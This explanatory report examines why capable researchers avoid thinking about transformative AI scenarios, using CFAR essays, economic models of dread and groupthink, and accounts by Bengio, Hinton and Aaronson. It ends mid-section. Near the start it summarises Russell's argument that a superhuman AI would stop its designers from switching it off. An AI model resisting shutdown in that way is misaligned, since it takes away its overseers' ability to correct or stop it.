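# Why people avoid thinking about transformative AI scenarios, and whether that avoidance slows technical alignment work

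## What is claimed about avoidance, and where the claim came from

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. People who try to imagine its arrival in detail soon come to what writers around 2020 called a Singularity scenario, a future in which AI far exceeds human ability and the outcome for humanity depends on what the AI does. Some of these futures are wonderful, and in others everyone dies. Technical alignment work is research on making AI systems reliably pursue what their designers and users intend. Many researchers who do it hope to make the good futures more likely than the bad ones.

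Many people with the skills for technical alignment research never engage with the scenarios that motivate it. Some may think the scenarios are nonsense. Others may stay away because of how thinking about them would feel, or what it would demand of them. This report uses "avoidance" for the second case, which differs from having thought about a question and disagreed.

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that the risk comes from the way engineers build AI and does not require malicious machines. Engineers give a machine a fixed objective to pursue, but people cannot write down everything they care about, so the objective always leaves something out. The damage stays small when the machine is weak. A machine of superhuman ability would pursue its objective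 at the expense of whatever its designers forgot, and it would stop them from switching it off, because it cannot reach its objective while it is off. Russell concludes that researchers must replace the fixed objective with something better, which is a technical task.

TIME's *Stuart Russell* also repeats a joke Russell tells about how little attention the problem gets. A superior alien civilisation emails humanity to say that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and gets an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of the office. The joke does not explain why people pay so little attention.

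### Salamon's bridge

In late 2019 the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Californian non-profit that teaches reasoning techniques in workshops, held a public question-and-answer thread. When somebody asked what the organisation was for, Anna Salamon of CFAR replied that her best current description was a "Center for Bridging between Common Sense and Singularity Scenarios". She meant this seriously as a description, though the name was a joke because it was far too long.

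She thought such a place was necessary because she had seen that people who start to take these scenarios seriously often become disoriented and lose some of their ordinary motives, habits or judgement. In her experience this was typically worse than losing a deeply held childhood religion, and people kept going wrong in similar ways. She had observed this closely, since about half of CFAR's staff workshop-days over the previous year had gone into programmes for potential alignment researchers, run jointly with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI risk research organisation. An institution could collect whatever had helped earlier waves of people and pass it on to the next. Her other reason was that the further a question is from daily life, the less people can rely on received wisdom or trial and error, and the more they need explicit reasoning, which they can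 practise.

Her explanation also uses the comparison with religion. Someone who stops believing in God may wonder for a while whether it is still worth getting up in the morning, because their reasons for doing so were tied to the belief. CFAR calls this kind of mistake a bucket error. A person treats two separate questions as one, so accepting a fact seems to force an unwelcome conclusion that does not follow.

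Avoidance appears in only two of the many confusions Salamon lists in her answer. Some people are unsure whether they want to take the scenarios in at all, since they might then "have to" move across the country, switch jobs or work all the time. Others wonder whether to keep the idea at arm's length so they can keep living in the same mental world as their friends. Nearly everything else in the answer concerns people who have already taken the idea in and are struggling with it. Salamon describes disorientation and argues for a bridge, but she does not estimate how many people turn back before they reach it or how much harm their absence does.

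A few weeks later, Salamon (2020) wrote in *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles* that many people had told her over the years that they chose not to think much about Singularity scenarios because they feared it would destabilise them. She suspected that many people who could do useful technical work on alignment were avoiding the topic for such reasons. Many had also told her that something they found at CFAR made them confident enough to try, and that they then did. At least one of them later said they had been wrong to feel reassured.

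### Three claims in one paragraph

All of that comes from one paragraph of her essay. The paragraph contains three claims that need quite different evidence, though they are easy to read as one.

The avoidance claim is that capable people stay away from these scenarios because of how thinking about them would feel or what it would demand. Salamon's evidence comes from conversations with "small hundreds" of people who were on their way to taking the scenarios seriously, which is a poor sample of capable researchers. People who avoid the subject thoroughly have little reason to discuss it with CFAR, her organisation, and people who find it silly have even less. CFAR's purpose also depended partly on whether the claim was true. A commenter on her essay, interstice, raised the possibility of a similar bias among researchers outside the main AI institutions. They may have an emotional stake in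 believing that the field cannot solve the problem unaided, because that belief gives their own work meaning. Insiders have the opposite stake. As the commenter acknowledged, this doesn't make the ideas worthless, but it is a reason not to rely on either group's account of the other's motives.

To establish the claim, researchers would have to find people who have the skills, know the arguments and do not already think them wrong, and then show that emotion keeps these people away from alignment work. One test is to offer people another paper to read. Someone who merely disagrees loses little by reading it, but an avoider may refuse even when it is free. Psychologists and economists call this refusal information avoidance, and they can test for it in experiments. Researchers could also look at what changes people's minds, since a good argument should move someone who disagrees, while an avoider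 may need to hear that accepting the argument will not wreck their life.

Salamon never quite says that avoidance slows technical alignment work. She says that capable people are missing, and leaves readers to infer that the work is slower as a result. She also argues that the best scientific work needs a visceral grasp of the problem, and gives the example of Richard Feynman, who took pains to picture the physics he was working on. If she is right, a researcher who handles the scenarios only as abstractions may do worse work without leaving the field. She measures neither effect. PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* says most bluntly that unless people take the topic seriously and act on it, nobody will be able to do anything about it. But PauseAI is a campaign, and it is talking about people in general, not the output of alignment researchers. The claim that avoidance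 slows alignment work is a natural inference, but it still needs its own evidence.

The inference depends on a chain of quantities:

number of people able to do the work × share who avoid the scenarios × share of those who would take up the work if they stopped avoiding × what each of them would add

The quantities multiply, so if any one of them is close to zero, the effect of avoidance on alignment work is too. The last is the most contested. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo compares alignment research with renewable energy and thinks alignment is much harder to accelerate, partly because the measures of progress are less clear and partly because money is less of a bottleneck. This difficulty suggests that avoidance slows the work less, but if the field doesn't lack money, it may well lack people, and then each person's avoidance matters more.

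*The current bottleneck is political will* raises a harder objection. It quotes the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who used to think that solving misalignment would take some deep new insight. He now thinks researchers know of about 40 measures, none of which seems that hard, that would together probably remove much of the problem. But he has become far more pessimistic about how many of them AI companies have the time or willingness to carry out. On that view, a hundred new researchers would mostly add measures to a list that the companies are not working through. The objection is limited, though, because according to the same essay nobody knows how to align a superintelligence robustly. That problem still needs research, and avoidance could still keep away people who would work on it.

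The tools claim is that mental techniques would make sustained thinking about the scenarios safer. The testimony for it comes from people who went to CFAR and then credited CFAR. Perhaps they were ready to start anyway, in which case the testimony reflects a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the people observed differ from those who are not. A proper test would randomly assign the techniques, follow both those who received them and those who did not for long enough to detect later regret, and measure harm as well as courage. Salamon herself warns that exercises that free people to consider strange ideas can also disable the habits that protect them from bad ones.

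None of the three claims implies the next. Avoidance could be common but barely slow alignment work, if companies are what holds that work back. Avoidance could also slow the work a great deal, yet no technique might be able to reduce it.

### Five reasons for not engaging

A talented machine-learning researcher might never mention AI catastrophe because they avoid thinking about it, but there are other possible reasons, and outsiders can't tell which applies from the silence alone.

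A researcher may never have heard the idea, at least not in a form worth answering. In *The inordinately slow spread of good AGI conversations in ML* (2022), a writer who had worked at MIRI says that very smart people in the field were still discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI) at roughly the 1995 level. The writer thinks many of them had not heard the argument in any detail. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, makes a similar claim about laypeople and policymakers. He says that most have never heard of extinction risk from AI, and that the organisations trying to persuade them skipped the step of informing them. His claim does not cover researchers, who have had far more chances to hear about the risk.

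A researcher may also think about transformative AI in private but keep quiet in public. The same essay treats this silence as the core of the problem, ranking it above self-deception and informed disagreement. People worry that their views fall outside the Overton window, the range of opinions a group treats as respectable, so when one of them changes their mind, their colleagues never find out. A commenter who had worked in a big technology company's AI laboratory recalled that raising the larger risks, even over lunch, was a faux pas. It distracted people, implied that their work was harmful, and marked the speaker as one of those odd people from LessWrong, the online forum where much of this debate takes place. *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger* advises people in this position to share their concerns as though the concerns were obvious and sensible.

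Other people have considered the idea and rejected it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the trouble it was causing. Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, held that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, polled AI researchers to refute the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* had made the case for worry. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* is a reply to Etzioni. In *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life*, a departing member of the forum gives a more methodical rejection, arguing that when an estimate is too uncertain the data support no conclusion, and that the remedy is to build models and test them.

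Russell calls many such arguments "various forms of denial". He suspects that tribalism, the urge to defend AI against perceived attack, explains one flat assertion that superhuman AI is probably impossible. He has good replies to several of the arguments. For instance, a machine can understand that it is causing trouble without counting that as a reason to stop. But Russell is inferring motives from the quality of the reasoning, and a person can sincerely believe a weak argument. Brooks, LeCun and Etzioni argued about these scenarios in public, which suggests they weren't avoiding them.

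Many researchers have probably not rejected concerns about transformative AI after careful thought. According to *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, most people in machine learning have an implicit sense, rather than a confident belief, that things will go well by default and that nothing needs to change until overwhelming evidence appears. People like that have neither weighed the question nor shied away from it.

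A researcher can also accept that the problem is real but judge it intractable. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the deep learning methods behind today's AI systems, thought something like this for years. Human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away and would probably work quite differently from the systems of the time, so he found it hard to see how anyone could design safety mechanisms for it. He describes this in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, written in 2023 after he changed his mind.

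The clearest examples of avoidance proper are the people who told Salamon that they stayed away from the scenarios for fear of being destabilised. Another commenter under her essay had friends who were furious at the suggestion that they rearrange their degrees to free up time, though they were high-performing, open-minded and surely understood the proposal. The commenter guessed that some part of them correctly foresaw their lives being turned upside down. Those arguments were about university courses, not AI, so they show only that able people do recoil in this way.

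Bengio had read Russell's book before publication and understood the argument, but he did not digest what it meant for him and his career, and he went on "somehow looking the other way". He also believed that the danger was remote and that little could be done about it yet. A questionnaire that let him choose only one answer would have recorded only his belief that human-level AI was a long way off.

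## Why a person might avoid a thought: the theoretical accounts

Bengio understood Russell's argument and still avoided thinking about it for years. At least four things could lead a capable person to do this. They may dread what they would feel, or work among people whose denial makes the truth harder to bear. They may be confused about what the argument would commit them to, or they may be guarding themselves, perhaps wisely, against bad arguments. Whether the person is making a mistake, and so whether anyone should try to talk them out of it, depends on which explanation is right.

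### Dread as a cost

Economists use the term anticipatory utility for the pleasure or dread a person feels now about what they expect later. Dread is unpleasant whether or not the feared event happens, so a person can reasonably want to limit it. Staying ignorant is one way to do that.

Some simple arithmetic shows when this would keep somebody away from a Singularity scenario. Suppose a researcher could spend a few weeks finding out whether the scenario is serious. Call the chance that it is serious p, the researcher's own gain from acting on it B, the dread they would feel D, and the cost of looking c. The researcher pays c whatever they find, but B and D arrive only if the scenario turns out to be serious. So they look only if

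p(B − D) > c

With the invented values p = 0.1, B = 5, D = 20 and c = 1, the left side is 0.1 × (5 − 20) = −1.5. After subtracting c, looking would leave the researcher 2.5 worse off, so they avoid it. Suppose that other people would gain 200 from the researcher's work if the scenario is serious. Counting everybody, looking is worth 0.1 × (5 + 200 − 20) − 1 = 17.5. The researcher's choice is sensible for them but bad for everyone else, like a factory owner's decision not to buy a chimney filter.

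In this example, a researcher would avoid looking even if they felt no dread. The expected value of looking would still be 0.1 × 5 − 1 = −0.5, so they would do better to spend those weeks on something else.

Without dread, the researcher looks if pB exceeds c, which means B must be more than c/p. With dread, B must be more than c/p + D. Dread therefore changes the decision only when B lies between c/p and c/p + D, which here means between 10 and 30. Below 10, the researcher has no private reason to look even without dread, and above 30 they will look despite it. Removing the dread from every machine learning researcher would change the behaviour only of those within that range. A paid fellowship that raised B above 30 would get people to look without reducing their dread.

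Better evidence can also strengthen avoidance. If p rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and nothing else changes, the calm researcher gets 0.5 × 5 − 1 = 1.5 and starts reading. The frightened one gets 0.5 × (5 − 20) − 1 = −8.5 and has more reason to stay away than before. At the original p, the frightened researcher would lose 1.5 by looking even if reading took no effort, so staying away is information avoidance.

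This arithmetic, though, assumes that a person who doesn't look feels no dread. Somebody who has heard of a 10% chance of catastrophe may already feel a tenth of the full dread, or 2 units. Looking would replace a certain 2 with a one-in-ten chance of 20, which also averages 2, so dread would not affect the decision. Dread can keep people from looking only if they can feel almost nothing about a danger they have half noticed, then feel it in full once they look. Many people probably can. But the calculation suggests that people who already worry in the background have less to lose by looking, and that some of them would find it a relief.

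### Denial that spreads

In the main model of economist Roland Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013), people cannot avoid seeing the news, but they choose afterwards whether to keep it in mind or push it away.

The model concerns a group working on a joint project that may be worth a lot or may be a disaster. News arrives about which it is. If the news is bad, a realist accepts it and stops working. A denier forgets it or explains it away, enjoys feeling hopeful for a while, and carries on with a project they ought to drop. Each person's eventual payoff is

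θ × [α × own effort + (1 − α) × average effort of everyone else]

where θ is what the work turns out to be worth and α is how far a person's fate depends on their own choice. When α is small, people mostly live with the consequences of what others do.

Bénabou found that a person's temptation to join in a group's denial depends on whether pressing on after bad news helps or harms the rest of the group. A sports team, for example, benefits from members who keep trying when the odds are poor. Their denial improves a realist's prospects, so the bad news hurts less and the realist has less reason to join in. When pressing on does harm, as at a bank that keeps buying toxic assets, other people's denial makes the future worse. Facing the facts then hurts more, and the temptation to look away grows. He calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle.

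Another invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the project is worth 10 if it is good and −10 if it is bad, and the prior chance that it is good is 80%. Let α be 0.2 and the disutility of effort be 1, and suppose that people feel a quarter of any expected gain or loss in advance. Bad news has just arrived.

If everyone else faces the truth, they stop work, and a realist expects neither a gain nor a loss. A denier expects a gain of 10, which brings 2.5 in pleasant feelings. But the denier also wastes 1 in effort and later loses 2 through their own share of the damage, so they end up 0.5 worse off than the realist.

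If everyone else is in denial, they press on, and a realist expects to lose 8 because of them, which feels like −2 now. A denier still feels hopeful, though less so than before. In the model, someone who habitually suppresses bad news knows that their rosy memories are unreliable, so they fall back on the original 80%. They expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, which feels like 1.5. The denier now feels 3.5 better than the realist, and denial still takes away 3, so it leaves them 0.5 better off.

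The people, the news and the stakes are the same in both cases. If the group starts out realistic it stays realistic, and if it starts out in denial nobody has a reason to stop. Writing q for the chance of good news, H for the project's value in the good case and L for its value in the bad one, Bénabou shows that both outcomes are possible, for people within some range of sensitivity to hope and dread, when

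(1 − q)(H − L) < (1 − α)(−L)

The right-hand side is the harm that other people's delusions do. In the example, the condition is 4 < 8, so it holds. If α were 0.8, the right-hand side would fall to 2, the condition would fail, and only one outcome would be possible at each level of sensitivity. Groups whose members share a common fate and can't easily leave are the most prone to collective denial.

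Everyone in the model has the same information, so people aren't copying others who seem to know more, as they do in ordinary conformity. Bénabou also cites some evidence from the 2008 financial crisis that insiders' optimism was sincere. Mid-level managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the bubble than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries. People who privately expected a crash would probably not have done that. But this doesn't show what made the managers optimistic, since people who were already optimistic about housing may have chosen those jobs.

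Bénabou mentions global warming as a problem that a single person has little power over, but he doesn't discuss AI. A company building advanced AI seems to fit his description quite well. The work could bring enormous benefits or end very badly, and no employee can escape the result by resigning. If rival companies will continue regardless, an employee who admits the danger must also admit that it is coming whatever they do. The model fits less well for somebody outside the industry, such as a mathematics student who could work on alignment but never thinks about it, because the student has no risky project to continue.

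Bénabou also extends his model to hierarchies. Managers affect their staff more than staff affect them, so staff end up sharing their managers' realism or denial. Avoidance among AI researchers should therefore cluster by laboratory and follow the views of each laboratory's leaders. But the same pattern would appear if employees simply trusted their leaders' judgement. A more informative test would be to tell researchers that rival companies had made a believable promise to stop if their safety tests went badly. That promise contains no information about how dangerous the technology would be if everyone carried on, so if it made researchers readier to admit the danger, Bénabou's mechanism would be a good explanation.

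In Bénabou's model, worse news can shock people out of denial, because their own mistakes would hurt them more. But when people's outcomes depend heavily on one another, a group that was realistic about moderately bad news can go into denial about terrible news. Bénabou thinks this is why organisations do well to protect dissenters in advance, since everybody may want to silence the person who brings bad news once it has arrived.

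### Two questions in one bucket

The earlier calculation took a person's dread (D) as given, but some of it may rest on a mistake. Salamon's standard example of a bucket error is a small girl who wants to be a writer. Her teacher tells her that she has misspelt "ocean" as "oshun". The girl denies it, bursts into tears and hides in a closet, still insisting that she can be a writer. She is treating whether she spelt the word correctly and whether she may pursue writing as a single question.

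The girl believes that if she misspelled the word, she can't be a writer. She can't bear that conclusion, so she denies the misspelling, when she should reject the link between the two. Salamon claims that the flinch does the girl some good. If she accepted the correction while still believing in the link, she would exchange a small error about spelling for a much larger one about her future.

This changes what a person should do when they notice themselves flinching. Salamon used to disapprove of it and force herself to look. Later she began asking what would be bad about knowing the answer, then listing the decisions the answer didn't settle and promising herself she could make those separately. She once noticed she was hurrying to buy a pizza before she could think about whether she ought to save the money. When she promised herself she could still have the pizza if she wanted it after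 thinking, her reluctance disappeared at once.

In another of her examples, somebody avoids asking whether advanced AI might arrive soon because they believe that, if it might, they would have to rethink all their plans. But they can find out first and then decide whether to rethink anything. The people who told Salamon they would "have to" move across the country or work all the time were in much the same position.

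In the earlier arithmetic, suppose that 12 of a researcher's 20 units of dread come from a mistaken belief that they would have to give up their career and friends. With B = 20, looking is worth 0.1 × (20 − 20) − 1 = −1, so they avoid it. Once they realize they wouldn't have to give those up, D falls to 8 and looking is worth 0.1 × (20 − 8) − 1 = 0.2. They now look, though they have learned nothing new about AI. The researcher in the original example, with B = 5, would still avoid looking because they have too little to gain.

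There isn't much evidence that people flinch from facts to protect themselves from false conclusions. According to *Bucket Errors*, a chapter in CFAR's own handbook, CFAR staff came up with the idea and it has no formal research behind it, although most of the organisation's alumni found that it rang true. The chapter draws on question substitution, in which people answer an easier question than the one they were asked. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and others have studied question substitution at length, but their research falls well short of showing that people avoid facts for this reason.

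Another difficulty is that separating the questions can remove only mistaken dread, and sometimes the unwelcome conclusion does follow. A person who stops believing in God may lose most of their friends. An engineer who decides that their company's work endangers everyone may have a reason to resign, and it would be dishonest to tell them otherwise.

In a comment on Salamon's 2020 essay, Zvi suggested that her comparison with losing a religion may be backwards. The people she describes agonise over whether they may still buy a cup of hot cocoa, and to him they sound more like people who have just found a religion and now have a purpose so important that everything else seems like a waste. Another commenter, Ben Pace, disagreed. He thought that losing faith in civilisation's ability to cope does feel like losing a god, because the power that made things all right has gone.

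Their disagreement affects how much the bucket account can explain. Someone who has lost a faith and wonders whether friendship still matters has made a bucket error. A convert's problem may be different, because they have acquired an enormous new goal that really does compete with their old ones for time and money. Separating the questions would not remove that competition.

### Avoidance as protection

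The avoided thoughts discussed so far were worth having, but most strange and alarming claims are false, and people need some way to avoid believing them. Salamon calls the habits that do this an "epistemic immune system". People distrust whatever sounds absurd, and they say they don't know when they lack respectable evidence. They keep beliefs in compartments, so that a surprising conclusion in one area doesn't overturn the rest of their life. Many also trust their distaste for certain people and ideas, and insist on caring about several things even when told that one goal matters more than all the others.

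All of these habits make it harder to take a Singularity scenario seriously, so people who want others to think about AI risk have a motive to weaken them. Salamon admits that CFAR's workshops sometimes did so. Weakening these habits may leave a person more easily taken in by the next strange idea.

If people switched the habits off only when they got in the way of the truth, the exception would apply every time, because everybody thinks their own beliefs are accurate. Jiro, another commenter under the essay, compared this to a rule that the police need a warrant to search your house unless you are guilty.

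Salamon tried to find a better rule by asking what a person's habits are being shaped to do. She uses the word "puzzle" for anything that gets someone to tinker and adjust to the results. She calls whittling a stick a reality-revealing puzzle because it teaches a child about wood and knives. Her example of a reality-masking puzzle comes from her time as a mathematics tutor. After some months she realised that she had been unconsciously training her students to act as though her explanations made sense. She found their confusion unpleasant to see and had learned to avoid noticing it.

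Salamon later wrote in a comment that the two cases differ in which process learns to control which. In whittling, the child's conscious self learns to predict something outside it. In the tutoring case, some other process learned to control what Salamon's conscious self could notice, partly through the students. She wanted to extend the distinction between reasoning and rationalising to cases like this, in which several people hide something together without anyone intending to. The AI laboratory where it was a faux pas to raise the larger risks over lunch may be another such case, since colleagues' wincing could teach speakers to drop the subject until nobody raised it.

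Salamon herself wasn't satisfied with the distinction. She imagines somebody with a deep "this freaks me out" reaction that shuts down their explicit reasoning whenever the reasoning gets too strange. If they learn to overrule the reaction, they can reason about more of the world, but they may also be ignoring something real that the reaction was picking up on. The same change reveals reality to one part of the person and masks it from another. This is a serious problem for the theory, because a researcher who recoils from a Singularity scenario is in this position and can't use the theory to decide which part to trust. James Payor, a commenter, suggested treating the recoil as evidence and finding out what it is responding to, which seems sensible.

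Scott Alexander's blog post *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013) defends resistance to arguments on grounds other than fear. A friend in business had complained that he couldn't hire people with the basic skill of believing arguments, by which he meant accepting the conclusion of a valid argument even when it is inconvenient. Alexander thought that lacking this skill might be no bad thing. He suspected that he was only describing compartmentalisation from a new angle, and noted that it can be useful. Psychologists use the term "learned helplessness" for giving up after repeated failure. Here a person has learned that in some subjects they can't tell good arguments from bad ones, so they stop letting arguments persuade them.

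A simple calculation shows why this can be rational. Suppose you give a strange claim a 1% chance of being true, and then you hear a persuasive case for it. If true claims of this sort come with a persuasive case 90% of the time, and false ones do 80% of the time, you should raise your estimate to only about 1.1%. You may not see what is wrong with the argument, but it would probably have seemed just as persuasive if the claim were false. If false claims come with a persuasive case only 5% of the time, you should raise your estimate to about 15%, which is enough to justify a few weeks of reading.

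How far this excuses a researcher depends on how well they can spot a bad argument. Someone who builds AI systems should do better than a layperson when the argument is about how those systems work, but may have no advantage when it is about politics or machines that nobody has built. People who can't judge an argument are usually right to defer to those who can, but this goes wrong if the experts are also staying quiet and each of them takes the others' silence as a considered opinion.

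Someone who reasons as Scott Alexander describes isn't, strictly speaking, avoiding anything. They may happily read the paper, admit that they can't find the flaw, and go back to work. An observer who sees only the last step could easily mistake it for fear.

### What would tell the accounts apart

| Explanation | Is staying away a mistake? | What should bring the person closer |
|---|---|---|
| Dread | Often not for the person, though it may be for everyone else | Less dread, or more private gain from acting; stronger evidence may repel them |
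| Collective denial | Not for one person while the others deny; yes for the group, if pressing on does harm | Confidence that other people will act on bad news |
| Bucket error | Yes, though it may prevent a worse one | Separating the fact from the decision it seems to force |
| Protection | Not if the person can't tell good arguments from bad in this area | Evidence that arguments of this kind, or the people making them, have been reliable |

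A researcher who offers people a paper on AI risk could learn more by varying the covering letter. In one version, the researcher might stress that the evidence has become stronger, which could put off those who dread the scenario. In another, they might promise that nobody will expect the reader to change jobs. That should help someone making a bucket error, but it would also help someone whose dread was well founded and who needed the promise. To distinguish these two cases, the researcher would have to leave the reader's actual situation unchanged and only point out that the reader could decide about AI and about their job at different times.

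What people do with the paper also helps distinguish these accounts. Someone who won't open it even when it is free and short is probably not showing epistemic learned helplessness, which gives them no reason to avoid reading. Someone who reads it with interest and then does nothing probably isn't driven by dread, though dread might set in when they start to think about what to do.

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same person, which makes it hard to say which one made the difference. Bengio remembers looking the other way, but he also thought the danger was remote and hard to do anything about. In the arithmetic of dread, remoteness lowers p, the chance that the scenario is serious soon enough to act on, and intractability lowers B. Together they could have kept him away even if he had felt no dread. So a person can honestly remember flinching from a thought and still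 be wrong that the flinch stopped them.

### Denying that AI will be capable

A person can also escape the conclusion by rejecting one of its premises. Someone who is sure that AI will never be very capable has no need to think about it causing a catastrophe. Several writers now accuse the public of reasoning this way. Big Think's *The rise of AI denialism* attributes the popularity of claims that AI progress is stalling to grief. It argues that society is in the first stage, denial, because people can't face losing their place as the most intelligent things on Earth. The writer, who has warned about superintelligence for more than a decade, admits to feeling overwhelmed too. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, Bregman argues that AI denial is now a problem of the political left, as climate denial was a problem of the right twenty years ago.

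Like the girl with her spelling, a person can't accept where the argument leads, so they deny the fact it starts from. Bénabou's model suggests that people suppress more bad news when their mistakes harm them less. Most members of the public lose little from day to day by underestimating AI, whereas a machine-learning researcher who does so will waste years on the wrong projects. If the charge is right, it should apply more to the public than to the people who could do technical alignment work. The researchers might find it easier to accept that AI will be powerful but deny that it will be dangerous.

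But people can underestimate AI without being afraid of it. They may have tried a poor chatbot once and never gone back. They may have watched investors promote cryptocurrency and now hear the same tone in claims about AI. Some suspect that companies talk up the dangers of their products to make them sound impressive. Any of these people could be badly wrong about AI without grieving over anything, so showing that they are wrong doesn't show that fear or grief is the cause.

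Sceptics can make the same charge in return. Interstice, the commenter who raised researchers' emotional stakes in the debate, argued in the same comment under Salamon's essay that if ideas about AI risk spread partly because they make a small group's work feel momentous, they will also make everyone else's work feel pointless. This offers a rival explanation for some of the disorientation that Salamon observed. She thinks people are disoriented because they are taking in something enormous, but on interstice's account they would feel part of that disorientation whether or not the scenarios were true. Interstice also said that nobody should bring up motives like these in an argument about AI risk itself.

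A fair test would look for bias on both sides. Experimenters could show everyone the same evidence about AI's abilities, then tell one group that very capable AI would cure most diseases and the other that it would probably kill everyone. If the second group forecasts slower progress, its members are adjusting their forecasts to avoid a frightening conclusion. Experimenters could also tell some believers that their own work could prevent a disaster and others that it would make no difference. If the first group rates the disaster as more likely, their forecasts are biased too. Either result would be a reason to trust the forecasters less, but it wouldn't settle how capable AI will become.

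## First-person accounts of avoidance and of disorientation

Experiments like these would show how people behave. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Scott Aaronson have also explained publicly why they avoided the subject for years. Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most famous prize, with Bengio and LeCun. He left Google in May 2023 and began warning people about AI. Aaronson is a quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin. In *OpenAI!*, a blog post from June 2022, he announced that he was taking a year's leave to work on the theory of alignment at OpenAI, the company that released ChatGPT later that year.

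Bengio and Aaronson had both known of concerns about AI risk for years, so ignorance doesn't explain their delay. Aaronson had known about the people who worried about AI risk since about 2005. Paul Christiano, one of the best undergraduates he worked with at MIT, had given up quantum computing for AI safety and helped start OpenAI's safety group. Bengio had a similar student, David Krueger. In *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (Wiblin, 2026), an interview from April 2026, Bengio said that Krueger had exposed him to these ideas and that he had been coming across them for more than a decade.

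### Pride in past work

Bengio began his research career in 1986 and had built his identity around the idea that his work was good for science and society. In his 2023 essay, he says that accepting the argument about AI risk meant questioning that idea. He found it painful to think that he might have contributed to something hugely destructive, and he expects most people in that position to push the thought away or look for a reassuring argument. In an interview with TIME that year, he compared the experience to believing you have behaved well all your life and then hearing that you have been building a bomb.

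Bengio gave the same explanation more bluntly in 2026 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. He said that he had been working on making AI smarter, that people want to feel good about their work, and that money had nothing to do with it. When Wiblin, the host, asked whether he really thought that was the reason, Bengio said yes.

The dread in the earlier arithmetic was about the future, but much of Bengio's was about what he had already done. A young mathematician who has never trained a neural network would have no such work to regret. If Bengio is typical, alignment work loses more veteran AI researchers than newcomers to avoidance. Avoidance would also be harder to relieve in veterans, because promising that they needn't change jobs wouldn't ease their guilt about the past.

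Hinton's remarks are shorter and harder to interpret. AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* reports that when people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he would quote Robert Oppenheimer, who led the project to build the atom bomb, as saying that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it. That answer doesn't deny the danger, so Hinton had at least heard the question and found a way to live with it. After he left Google, Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that he consoled himself with the "normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. In Bénabou's terms, he was saying that α is small, meaning his own choices hardly affected what happened. Calling it an excuse suggests that it didn't wholly convince him.

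None of the three says he stayed away because the thought of everyone dying frightened him. Aaronson comes closest, writing that if he had tried harder to reach the right answer early, he might have had to weaken his filters and let in many dubious worries that would have "paralyzed" him. He is describing what Salamon calls an epistemic immune system, and he seems glad to have had one. Bengio describes horror, but it came after he had accepted the argument. He wrote in 2023 that on some days he wished he could brush the thoughts away, or be as he was before that year.

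### Nothing useful to do

Aaronson's main reason was that he couldn't see how to help. Even if AI was a huge danger, he used to ask, "what on earth do you want me to do about it today?" He thought people knew so little about a future superintelligence that anything they did would probably be useless or make things worse.

Some readers of Aaronson's blog asked what it would take to get him to work on alignment. He replied that he would need a technical question, even a small one, that he might be able to answer and on which he felt he had an unusual angle. He added that he had a terrible record of working on things merely because he felt he should. Jan Leike of OpenAI saw the exchange and wrote to ask whether he was serious.

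By then the field had questions that suited Aaronson, such as how an AI can learn in an environment where one wrong move could be fatal, or whether a weaker agent can check the work of a stronger one. His own field, complexity theory, is highly relevant to checking because it studies how much harder it is to find a solution than to recognise one.

A question like that raises B in the arithmetic of dread, where B is the researcher's own gain from getting involved. Aaronson got a problem he wanted to solve and AI systems good enough to test ideas on. He gives no sign that his feelings about catastrophe changed. If many capable people are like him, publishing good open problems may bring more of them into alignment work than any technique for managing fear.

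Hinton and Bengio also had a reason that didn't depend on their feelings. They thought the danger was far away. Hinton had thought systems cleverer than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", according to WRTV. Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers* reports that he had long considered neural networks inferior to brains, but by 2023 he tentatively expected AI to outsmart humans in 5 to 20 years. Bengio came to the same range for human-level AI, with 90% confidence.

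Both men changed their minds when the evidence changed, as people who had honestly disagreed would. Bengio first reacted to ChatGPT by looking for its failures, and he found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it performed. Someone determined to avoid the conclusion could have kept collecting failures.

Bengio himself doesn't think the evidence was enough. He told 80,000 Hours that for most people reason alone is too weak to overcome an emotion, and that they need another emotion to counter it. For him, that was love for his children. He described the same change in *'Godfather of AI' Yoshua Bengio on why AI can behave unpredictably* (Pomeroy and Whiting, 2026), where he recalled wondering whether his one-year-old grandson would have a life at 21, or live in a democracy.

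Bengio's grandchild and ChatGPT arrived within about a year of each other, so he can't easily tell from memory how much each affected him. He presumably loved his children just as much in 2019, when he read Russell's book and carried on as before. Love for a grandchild raises B by making some of the benefit to other people a benefit to oneself. But if p, the chance that the scenario is serious, is 0.01 and the burden of looking is 1, B must exceed the dread by more than 100. If p is 0.1, the difference need only be more than 10. Love might therefore have been enough to move Bengio only after ChatGPT had raised p.

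### Reputation and pay

Soon after announcing his move, Aaronson added a reply to critics who might sneer at him for waiting until AI safety was respectable. He admitted that he had avoided the subject until he could point to systems such as GPT-3, a language model, and DALL-E 2, an image generator, if anyone criticised him for taking it seriously.

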